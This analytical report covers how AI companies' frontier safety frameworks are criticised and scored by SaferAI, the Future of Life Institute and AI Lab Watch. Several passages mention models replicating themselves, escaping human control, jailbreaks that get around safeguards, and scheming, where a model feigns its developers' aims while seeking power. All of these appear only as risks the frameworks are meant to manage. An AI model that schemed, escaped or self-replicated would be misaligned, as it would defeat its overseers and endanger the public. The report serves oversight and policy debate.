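# Safety groups' case against leaving frontier AI safety frameworks voluntary

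## What is a frontier safety framework, and why did SaferAI's founder call the first ones "risk management done wrong"?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The idea took shape in September 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies", or RSPs. Scaling means making models more capable, mostly with more computing power. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a company should state which abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve.

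Anthropic (2023) adopted the first RSP that month, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks allow, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards include security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat, and tests in which experts try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

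Governments then took up the practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with frameworks as of December 2025.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit for AI risk management, scores these documents. Its founder, Campos (2025), acknowledged in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI also co-wrote the framework of one signatory, G42. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, grades the companies in its AI Safety Index. AI Lab Watch, a one-person project, has scored companies on their safety practices.

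### The standard Campos applied

SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, had decided what a good framework should contain before there was much to score. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, he published his criticism under a forum name, as simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He had spent some months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, nuclear power above all, and sat on committees that write AI standards. His complaint was that the authors of RSPs had started from scratch when other industries already had a working method. It has six steps:

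1. Set a risk tolerance: the most risk the project will accept, stated as how likely a harm is and how severe.
2. Identify the risks, using a systematic method so that as few as possible escape notice.
3. Assess how likely and how severe each one is, and compare the result with the tolerance.
4. Treat the risks, by changing the system or its surroundings until each falls within the tolerance. Taking away a model's internet access would be one such change.
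5. Monitor the risks while the project runs.
6. Report the results, especially to the people who bear the risk.

The first step matters most because the later ones refer back to it. Campos's example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which wants reactor designs that would suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. The best operating plants do about a hundred times better. A designer who can't show that a reactor meets the limit has failed, even if nobody can identify a specific fault. Campos wanted AI companies to bear the same burden of proof, so that "we don't know" would count against them. As he read it, an RSP more or less begins at step five, with the company testing for worrying abilities before it has said how much risk it would accept or worked out how much there is.

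He compared the parts of METR's proposal with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management guideline.

| Part of an RSP | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria: how much risk, and of what type, the organization may take | No likelihoods, so no argument that a model below the limit is safe |
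| Protections and evaluation: necessary safeguards, and tests for early warning signs | Risk analysis and evaluation: sources, likelihoods and consequences, compared with the criteria | No systematic search for risks, and little on abilities that become dangerous in combination |
| Response: a pause if protections lag behind | Risk treatment: a plan with responsible people, resources and deadlines | No target that the safeguards must meet |
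| Accountability: ways for outsiders to check and criticize | Monitoring, review and reporting | Broadly similar, but Anthropic promised to publish test results only after releasing a model |

ISO 31000 is not a strict standard, and Campos admitted that specialists from the medical device industry consider it extremely weak. It also lets each organization set its own risk criteria, so a company could comply while accepting a dreadful level of risk. The standard would add a requirement that the company choose its criteria and defend them.

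### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

The missing tolerance was the first of three failures that Campos singled out. His best example is Anthropic's explanation of why an ASL-3 model would not escape by itself. Anthropic wrote that such a model is unlikely to be able to persist in the real world and unlikely to get past even simple security measures. "Unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Campos doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate anything below 1 in 1,000, and he found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarming.

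The sentence is even looser than he suggested, because a lasting escape requires a model both to beat the security and to keep operating outside, and each is unlikely. If the two are independent, two chances of 1 in 10 make 1 in 100, and two chances of 1 in 1,000 make one in a million. They probably aren't independent, because a model capable enough to beat the security is more likely than most to keep operating outside, which brings the combined chance closer to that of a single event. A careful reader could take Anthropic's wording to mean anything between 1 in 10 and one in a million.

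Numerical estimates matter after an accident as well as before one. If a model escaped after the company had put the chance at 1 in 1,000, that would be strong evidence that the company had misjudged the risk. If it had put the chance at 1 in 10, it might just have been unlucky, though people could fairly ask why it went ahead at those odds. If it had said only that an escape was "unlikely", nobody could tell whether it had misjudged the risk or been unlucky.

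Capability thresholds have a related problem. ARC Evals had suggested, as a danger line for bioweapons, a model that lets most people with a life sciences degree do about as well as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked why the line was "most", and whether it would be acceptable for the model to do this for only 10% of them. It might be, but no one can tell without a criterion such as "no more than a 0.1% chance of killing over 1% of humanity", and ARC Evals had offered none. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) left this gap open. Signatories must say when a risk becomes intolerable, but they may define that point by a model's capabilities or by estimates of risk, among other things. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR reviewed in 2025 contain capability thresholds.

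Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, defended the thresholds that same month. He liked that Anthropic had named concrete test results that would force it to act, and he thought the probability that the ASL-3 tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90%. His estimate supports Campos's criticism about as much as it weakens it, because it still allows a several percent chance of failure and was a personal estimate with no counterpart in Anthropic's policy. Christiano also called the tests extremely rough and wanted later ones to have a clearer relationship to risk. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison by the think tank IAPS, used maximum risk tolerances between 0.01% and 0.00000001% a year and judged that Anthropic's thresholds probably exceeded them.

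### Can anyone put a probability on it?

The most serious objection is that the probabilities Campos wanted may not exist in any usable form. A reactor analyst can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failures of pumps, valves and operators, many of which have a track record. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a language model that the public uses for many different purposes. One commenter on the essay argued that experts could at best produce a lower bound, by adding up the known ways a system could fail, and that a wrong number does more harm than a vague sentence because people believe it.

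Campos, answering as simeon_c, agreed that the field is bad at measuring these risks and that experts cannot by default put an upper bound on them. He expected the first estimates to be overconfident, as he thought they had been in nuclear safety in the 1970s, when reactors looked far less predictable than they do in hindsight. He proposed having trained forecasters express this uncertainty as wide estimates and checking the numbers against detailed accident scenarios.

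It is a fair answer to the charge that numbers mislead. It is less useful for the original purpose of showing that risk is below a tolerance, which requires the upper bound. By Campos's own principle, a company that can't supply that bound has failed and should not proceed. He mostly accepted this. He thought the risk from fully general language models would be too high to keep scaling them by more than a factor of about 10,000, and he predicted that companies would resist a real risk assessment because the result would probably be "stop". People who want development to continue until tests find a danger will see the missing probabilities as a gap to fill in over time. Campos saw them as a reason to hold off, so the disagreement about method is largely about who has the burden of proof.

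### Risks that nobody listed

The second failure he identified was that companies claimed to scale responsibly without any process for making their list of risks comprehensive. An RSP therefore covers only the dangers the company happened to think of. He noted that engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident that occurred there was possible, and that at Fukushima everything went wrong at once.

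This point was hard to dispute, because Anthropic had written in the policy itself that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive. It had also written that it concentrated on the sources of catastrophe it thought likely to arise first, which were misuse and autonomous replication. That is a defensible way to begin, but it doesn't answer Campos's objection that the company had no procedure for finding the risks it had left out.

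He then tried to estimate how much risk might remain, which is the weakest part of the essay. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers around him for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, assuming companies could measure capabilities no better than they did then. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%, which adds up to about 40% over a decade. But Campos did not say how many people he asked, who they were or how he put the question, and people who work on AI risk near a critic of AI companies are unlikely to be a representative sample. The range shows little more than that some informed people were very worried.

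Campos proposed a better way of getting the number. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a representative spread of views and no conflicts of interest. The panel would estimate, for example, the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals an ASL-3 model, and the chance that someone would use a stolen model to build a bioweapon. Multiplying the two gives the probability of one path to catastrophe. Other questions would cover accidents and misuse without theft. The method would be public. He thought five people could produce a solid first version of his whole approach in six months.

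### The white knight clause

The third failure concerned the promise to stop. METR worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, which could leave the world worse off. It therefore suggested an exception that would, in some scenarios, let a company keep scaling if it found the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

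Campos named this the "white knight clause" and said it makes commitments ineffective, because no company thinks it is the bad actor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would say they need to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they are keeping power from concentrating. Each could invoke the clause sincerely. Campos doubted that the duty to inform the state would help, because a state alert enough to act on such a warning would presumably not have left the problem to a company.

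Anthropic's version was narrower, as Campos acknowledged. It applied to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, and required consultation with governments. He also pointed out in a comment that Anthropic had promised to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment, which could mean holding back a product while training continued. That reading is too harsh on the whole document, since the section on testing requires Anthropic to pause training if the security measures for the next level are missing. His point about rivals was stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in an update that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant yet. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR present the original idea, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned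 it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Still, ISO 31000 supports Campos less here than elsewhere, because its list of ways to treat a risk includes taking more of it to pursue an opportunity. His real objection was political: no company has the right to decide whether to raise catastrophic risk for everybody else. Deleting the clause also wouldn't resolve METR's worry about reckless rivals. A rule that bound the rivals too would address both concerns. Campos suggested a private approximation, in which each large company would promise to adopt sufficient safety measures if all the others did, with enforcement and government permission to get around antitrust law.

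### What he wanted instead, and what the defenders gave him

Campos first proposed renaming the policies "voluntary safety commitments", because "responsible scaling" implies to legislators that scaling will continue and is under control. He also wanted each policy to open by stating that companies made these promises on their own, in the middle of a race, that nobody can show them to be sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. Each policy should then point to measures that *would* be sufficient, he argued, and the law should require those measures, on the model of standard risk management.

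He therefore opposed writing the RSPs of 2023 into law, though he would have accepted an extremely ambitious version. He expected companies to lobby for the weak version, and legislators to agree because it seemed to involve no trade-off between safety and progress.

The defenders conceded quite a lot. The day after the essay appeared, METR edited its page, citing feedback from readers, to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Christiano had taken the same position: some companies would never sign up, nobody would properly oversee those that did, and the public should demand more safety than companies will volunteer. He granted that a private company which imposes a 1% risk of extinction isn't acting responsibly, and that the name might be wrong. (Anthropic has kept it, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*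 (2026) now opens by calling the policy a "voluntary framework".)

Christiano would not concede that RSPs do harm. He thought Anthropic's policy already reduced risk, because it made protective work urgent and a pause more likely. A very good RSP, he thought, might cut the risk tenfold. He also expected RSPs to make regulation easier by giving legislators working practices to build on and the public something definite to criticize. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had believed RSPs would make regulation harder.

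Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, pressed this point in a reply under the essay. He agreed that current RSPs were insufficient but said that nobody's disagreement depended on that. He had already argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that enacting good RSPs was a necessary first step, and he expected AI's growing economic importance to create repeated opportunities for stricter laws. Campos answered that he thought a poor first law would last, because legislators rarely return to a rule that looks good enough. The irritating cookie banners that followed Europe's privacy law, for example, were still there years later. Aviation and nuclear safety did become much stricter, but over decades and after accidents. He asked for a single example of a safety regime that had improved substantially within five years without an accident.

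Nobody produced it in the exchange. Karnofsky answered that individual companies revise their policies much faster than industries revise their standards. He was right about the speed. Anthropic's changelog shows eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026. But Campos had asked for improvement, and a company that can tighten its own policy in a few months can also loosen it in that time.

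## How does SaferAI rate the frameworks, and what did it find?

In the 2023 essay, Campos told companies what their policies lacked. Scoring the policies required a full description of what they should contain. Campos and colleagues (2025) provided one, a risk management process for frontier AI that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. SaferAI's researchers broke it down into 65 criteria and assessed each company's framework against them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the method most fully in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI paper that Campos co-wrote.

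The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** its risk tolerance, and the measurable thresholds that follow from it.
- **Risk treatment:** its safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control, and its checks that they keep working.
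- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, who audits, and what outsiders get to know.

Most of this resembles the six steps of 2023. The main addition is paired thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a matching level of strength, and both levels should be measurable. For instance, a company might write that once a model passes a given test of bioweapons knowledge, jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) must succeed less than 1% of the time. If the company can't meet the safeguard threshold, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

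Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company scores 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers the subject decently but leaves important gaps, and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than "we will", because a framework is supposed to settle the company's response before the danger arrives, while outsiders can still examine it. On some criteria, a company can make up for vague promises by letting a third party check what it does.

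### One score, worked through

A score sheet that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 shows how the scores are calculated. For risk tolerance, 80% of the score depends on whether the company defines a tolerance, and is the average of three equally weighted criteria of increasing strictness. The other 20% depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators.

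| Criterion | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a tolerance at least in words | 25% | 90% |
| Gives at least a scenario with a probability | 0% | 75% |
| Gives both severity and probability as numbers | 0% | 50% |
| Average of these three (weight 80%) | 8% | 71% |
| Process for setting the tolerance (weight 20%) | 0% | 0% |
| **Score for risk tolerance** | **7%** | **57%** |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, beat Anthropic easily here and still finished far behind it overall, with 18% to Anthropic's 35%. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of its dimension and the dimension makes up a quarter of the total, so it accounts for less than 9% of the final score. xAI's 57% was worth about five points overall, and Anthropic's 7% about half a point.

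That is a strange result for a method derived from Campos's essay, which based everything else on the risk tolerance. In a weighted average, high scores for security or governance can offset a missing tolerance, so a company can rank first almost without one. The total therefore measures how much of the recommended content a framework contains, not whether the company could show that its risk is within a tolerance, which was Campos's test in 2023.

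### From six companies to twelve

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that xAI came last of the six companies with zero, Meta and the French company Mistral rated "very weak", OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated "weak", and Anthropic came first. A "strong" rating required more than 4 out of 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of the system, described every company as far from it.

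By the second round, in July 2025, SaferAI had switched to percentages. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and none rated better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both fallen since 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind.

SaferAI had also changed what it counted, so those falls do not necessarily show a decline in safety. The first round gave credit for any public document, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Later assessments cover only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues defend the change by arguing that a paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits the company to keep doing it. They add that large companies publish more and so had more chances to collect points. These are good reasons, but the change also means that a company with plenty of safety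 research and few firm commitments would score lower without having changed anything. Campos explained Google's low score in roughly this way.

The SaferAI paper followed in December 2025, with a revision in March 2026. It covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks under their Seoul summit commitments. Six other signatories, including Mistral, had published none. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table gives the scores from the revised paper.

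| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
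| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** | **18%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **28%** | **51%** |

Anthropic's row covers the May 2025 version of its policy, before the company loosened its pause commitment. The ranking differs from other scorecards, which put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta because they cover more than the framework.

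### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table gives the score for an imaginary company that copies the best provision any of the twelve companies has published on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest score achieved on each criterion and combining those scores with the usual weights. The imaginary company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, which answers the obvious complaint that SaferAI marks companies against an ideal nobody could meet.

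The 28% for analysis and evaluation looks too low, however, because it only matches OpenAI's own score. A company that copied the best of every framework would beat OpenAI in that dimension, since G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scores 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, compared with OpenAI's 10%. Applying the July 2025 weights to the best scores in the paper gives a maximum of about 40% for the dimension and about 54% overall.

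The correction changes the total by only three points, but it affects how SaferAI explains the pattern. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has an adoption problem, since banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and audit departments for decades and AI companies could copy them. Analysis and evaluation may have an innovation problem, because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI. On the published figures, the median company trails the ceiling by 55 points in governance and only 11 in analysis. With a ceiling of 40%, the analysis gap is about 23 points, so companies have more to copy than SaferAI supposed. xAI's draft framework had also earned 50% in July 2025 for putting numbers on both the severity and the probability of the harm it would accept. Companies can evidently write down such a limit without new science, though proving that a model stays within it may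 well require some.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which complicates the ceiling further. That framework ranks third, above Meta and Google DeepMind, and the paper discloses the connection only in footnotes. G42 has the top score for outside audits (90%) and for a management committee on risk (90%, when the next best company has 25%), so part of what SaferAI presents as the industry's existing practice is text it helped write. That doesn't make the provisions impractical, since G42 did adopt them. But a framework drafted with SaferAI's help will naturally match SaferAI's criteria, and the authors reviewed one another's scores without an outside reviewer. Their general safeguard against bias is to publish the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Readers can therefore check G42's scores, though it would have been better for someone else to assign them.

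It is also unclear how much the best provisions prove. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer is a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leaders in capability. The leaders might be able to learn from the other companies. But as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, ambitious promises may also be easier to make for companies whose models are unlikely to trigger them.

### What nearly every framework lacks

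Campos's complaint about risks that nobody listed still holds. Eight of the twelve companies score 0% for looking for them, and the other four score 10%. On the more detailed sheet from July 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, four of the five companies score 0% and OpenAI scores 3%. Companies mostly watch two to four familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Methods for a wider search exist. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for harmful behavior without a fixed list, in a 2022 research paper. OpenAI promised a team to find new categories of risk in an early version of its framework, so the gap is hard to attribute to immature science.

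Meta scores highest on risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI, which has since replaced its draft, with 13%. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say how likely such a harm could be before it would refuse to go ahead. No company specifies both severity and likelihood. Similarly, no company scores above 10% for measurable limits on how often people can get around its protections against misuse.

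**Safeguards against loss of control.** The median score for measures against a model that escapes human control is 6%. Google DeepMind writes that it is researching approaches. Anthropic promises to develop an affirmative case that its models are safe, without saying how. OpenAI lists properties it would want a model to have, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own. Stelling and colleagues accept that this vagueness may be honest, because nobody has solved the problem. But a company can still promise to stop if it lacks a safeguard. Four companies share the best score for a pause commitment, 50%. One of them is xAI, which writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

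**Independent oversight.** Other dangerous industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who profit by taking it. Only Anthropic has anything close to an executive risk officer, and it is unclear whether that officer makes the decisions or checks them. Seven companies score 0% on internal audit. OpenAI scores 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the leadership, but the leadership can decide without it. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, though such a promise would take very little effort to write into a policy.

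### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI scores documents, so a careful company will score badly if it writes little down, and a well-written policy will earn even a careless company a good score. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scores could be wrong in either direction. They argue that the criteria cover things a company ought to disclose, and that a low score means the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is reasonable as a judgment of the document, but outsiders can't determine whether the company itself is unsafe without an independent audit.

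The scores also show only whether a process exists, not whether it is any good. A company can earn full marks for having capability thresholds even if it sets them so high that a dangerous model never reaches them. It can also hire auditors who don't understand AI. SaferAI says its method can't detect either problem, because that would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work. High scores therefore deserve more suspicion than low ones. A framework that never mentions internal audit certainly doesn't commit the company to it, but a company that scores 75% may have committed to an audit process that doesn't work.

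One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. SaferAI admits that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI's results suggest that this judgment strongly affects the scores. The July 2025 round covered frameworks published that year, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute dates OpenAI's current framework to April 2025, so both assessments should concern the same text. OpenAI nevertheless fell from 90% to 50% for describing its capability thresholds and rose from 25% to 50% for its pause commitment, while its total was 33% both times. Stricter criteria may explain some of the falls, since at least one that used to cover "most" risks now covers all of them. But SaferAI says it keeps its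 method fixed so that people can track progress, and a 40-point shift on an unchanged document is larger than most of the progress they could hope to see. Small differences between companies, such as Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind, are therefore not meaningful.

SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, risk management in other high-risk industries, even though those industries had decades to develop their methods. It argues that regulators and investors may expect AI companies' frameworks to give the same assurance. But the paper scores only AI companies, so nobody knows whether a well-run nuclear operator or airline would get 95% or 60% on the same scale. The median score of 18% therefore doesn't show how far AI companies are from actual practice in those industries.

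## What do the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch add, and do the scorecards agree?

SaferAI scores what companies promise. AI Lab Watch and FLI's AI Safety Index also try to grade what companies do, which can differ. For example, xAI's draft framework set specific limits on its models' dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those limits, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues report this in a footnote, citing AI Lab Watch.

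### How FLI arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Best grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, and outside checks on those tests | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- |
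| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and risks, and positions on regulation | B+ |

FLI's staff begin by compiling an evidence sheet for each indicator. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, and the rest comes from journalists, outside researchers and a 35-question survey that FLI sends to each company. The sheets also list relevant rules in the EU, China and several American states, so reviewers can see what the law already requires of a company.

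Seven outside experts then assign letter grades, each in the domains they know best. The standards are absolute, so every company could fail or every company could get an A. FLI doesn't tell the reviewers how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. It converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains. Current Harms, which includes watermarking and user privacy, therefore counts as much in the overall grade as Existential Safety. For someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk, the domain grades are more useful than the overall one.

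The Future of Life Institute dates its first edition, which covered six companies, to November 2024. These are the overall results for the top three companies since then:

| Edition | Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

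The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) evidently rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66 is almost a B- (2.7) but counts as a C+ (2.3). OpenAI lost a grade when its score fell by just 0.03 points between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, though it is still listed as a C+ in one place in the July text. Scores changed more among lower-ranked companies, with Meta rising from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI falling from 1.17 to 0.65, an F.

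### What the reviewers thought of the frameworks

In the Safety Frameworks domain, the July 2026 grades were B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no published framework, got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also have no published framework, but they got a D- because they have signed general safety commitments and employ safety teams. That grade is generous for companies without a published framework, and it is only one step below xAI's.

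The reviewers' main complaint was that companies seldom say in numbers what would trigger stronger safeguards. The evidence sheets that the Future of Life Institute gave them support this. Google DeepMind wants to prevent "severe" harm and "significant but not severe" harm, but defines neither in detail. Meta uses benchmark results to decide whether a model is high-risk for some kinds of cyberattack, but it discloses no such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. xAI gives numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but it doesn't connect them to particular safeguards or say who would act on them. The institute's panel called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

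The panel also criticized how the companies oversee themselves, including the power of OpenAI's leaders to override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes, and the framework doesn't provide for internal or external audits. Meta gives its board no power over deployment decisions. Anthropic did best, with a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports.

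These criticisms closely resemble SaferAI's. The index adds more in the Risk Assessment domain, where FLI asks what companies have actually done. None of the nine had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. OpenAI disclosed that its model was in broad use inside the company before external testing finished. A reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit" of its safety evaluations, even though its framework earned credit for promising third-party audits. Both can be true, since an audit of procedures is different from an audit of test results, but someone who read only the framework would miss the distinction.

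Changes in the framework grades need some caution. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C for their frameworks, and Google DeepMind and Meta each got a D+. All four grades were higher a year later. But OpenAI's grade, like some of its SaferAI scores, rose even though its framework hadn't changed. Anthropic rose from C to B- even though it had loosened its pause commitment between the two editions, a retreat that one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its framework had also become more detailed, and the reviewers presumably gave more credit for the added detail than they took away for the weaker commitment. SaferAI's weighted average also allows added detail to offset a weaker commitment.

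### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, launched AI Lab Watch in 2024. He later redid the content from scratch. The rebuilt scorecard listed actions that would make AI development safer and scored the public evidence that companies were taking them. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores as of July 13 that year:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
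|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
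| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** |

Microsoft scored 3% and DeepSeek 1%. Stein-Perlman gave a fifth of the total weight to "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working to gain power, and no company scored above 8% on it. The scores were just as bad for extreme security, which means protecting models from the world's best state hackers. In a newsletter post listed on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, he complained that companies' published policies aimed for a level of security he considered very inadequate for powerful AI. He also built a second site to analyze companies' tests for dangerous abilities, according to *I made a new safety scorecard*.

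Stein-Perlman said on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls. When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, commenters asked why the site had so many numbers if he felt that way, and one asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. He answered that the numbers conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. His answer holds for a comparison between 44% and 1%, but it is harder to defend for Google DeepMind's four-point lead over OpenAI, which a modest change in the weights could reverse.

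Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he said he might return or hand it to someone else. The scores therefore reflect mid-2025 and don't cover the models or frameworks that companies have published since.

His views on regulation were less settled than Campos's. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), he wrote that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which make large developers publish frameworks, seemed to him too weak to achieve much. But experts he trusted were more optimistic, so he concluded that both would be substantially good, "for reasons I don't really understand". He also thought that strong regulation was not under consideration and that every leading American AI company opposed it to some degree. The post is mostly a record of how companies lobby, and he did not argue there that a law should specify what a framework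 must contain.

### Do the three agree?

All three groups had scores available in July 2025, so that month is the fairest point of comparison. Five companies appear on all three lists.

| Company | SaferAI | FLI, overall | FLI, frameworks only | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ (2.64) | C | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.10) | C | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C- (1.76) | D+ | 21% |
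| Meta | 22% | D (1.06) | D+ | 5% |
| xAI | 18% | D (1.23) | D+ | 3% |

Anthropic ranks first on every scorecard, but no company gets a good mark. For the five companies, any two scorecards put eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order, which is decent agreement given how differently the groups work.

The scorecards disagree most about Meta. SaferAI's later paper scores Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, and cites AI Lab Watch scores of 5% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind.

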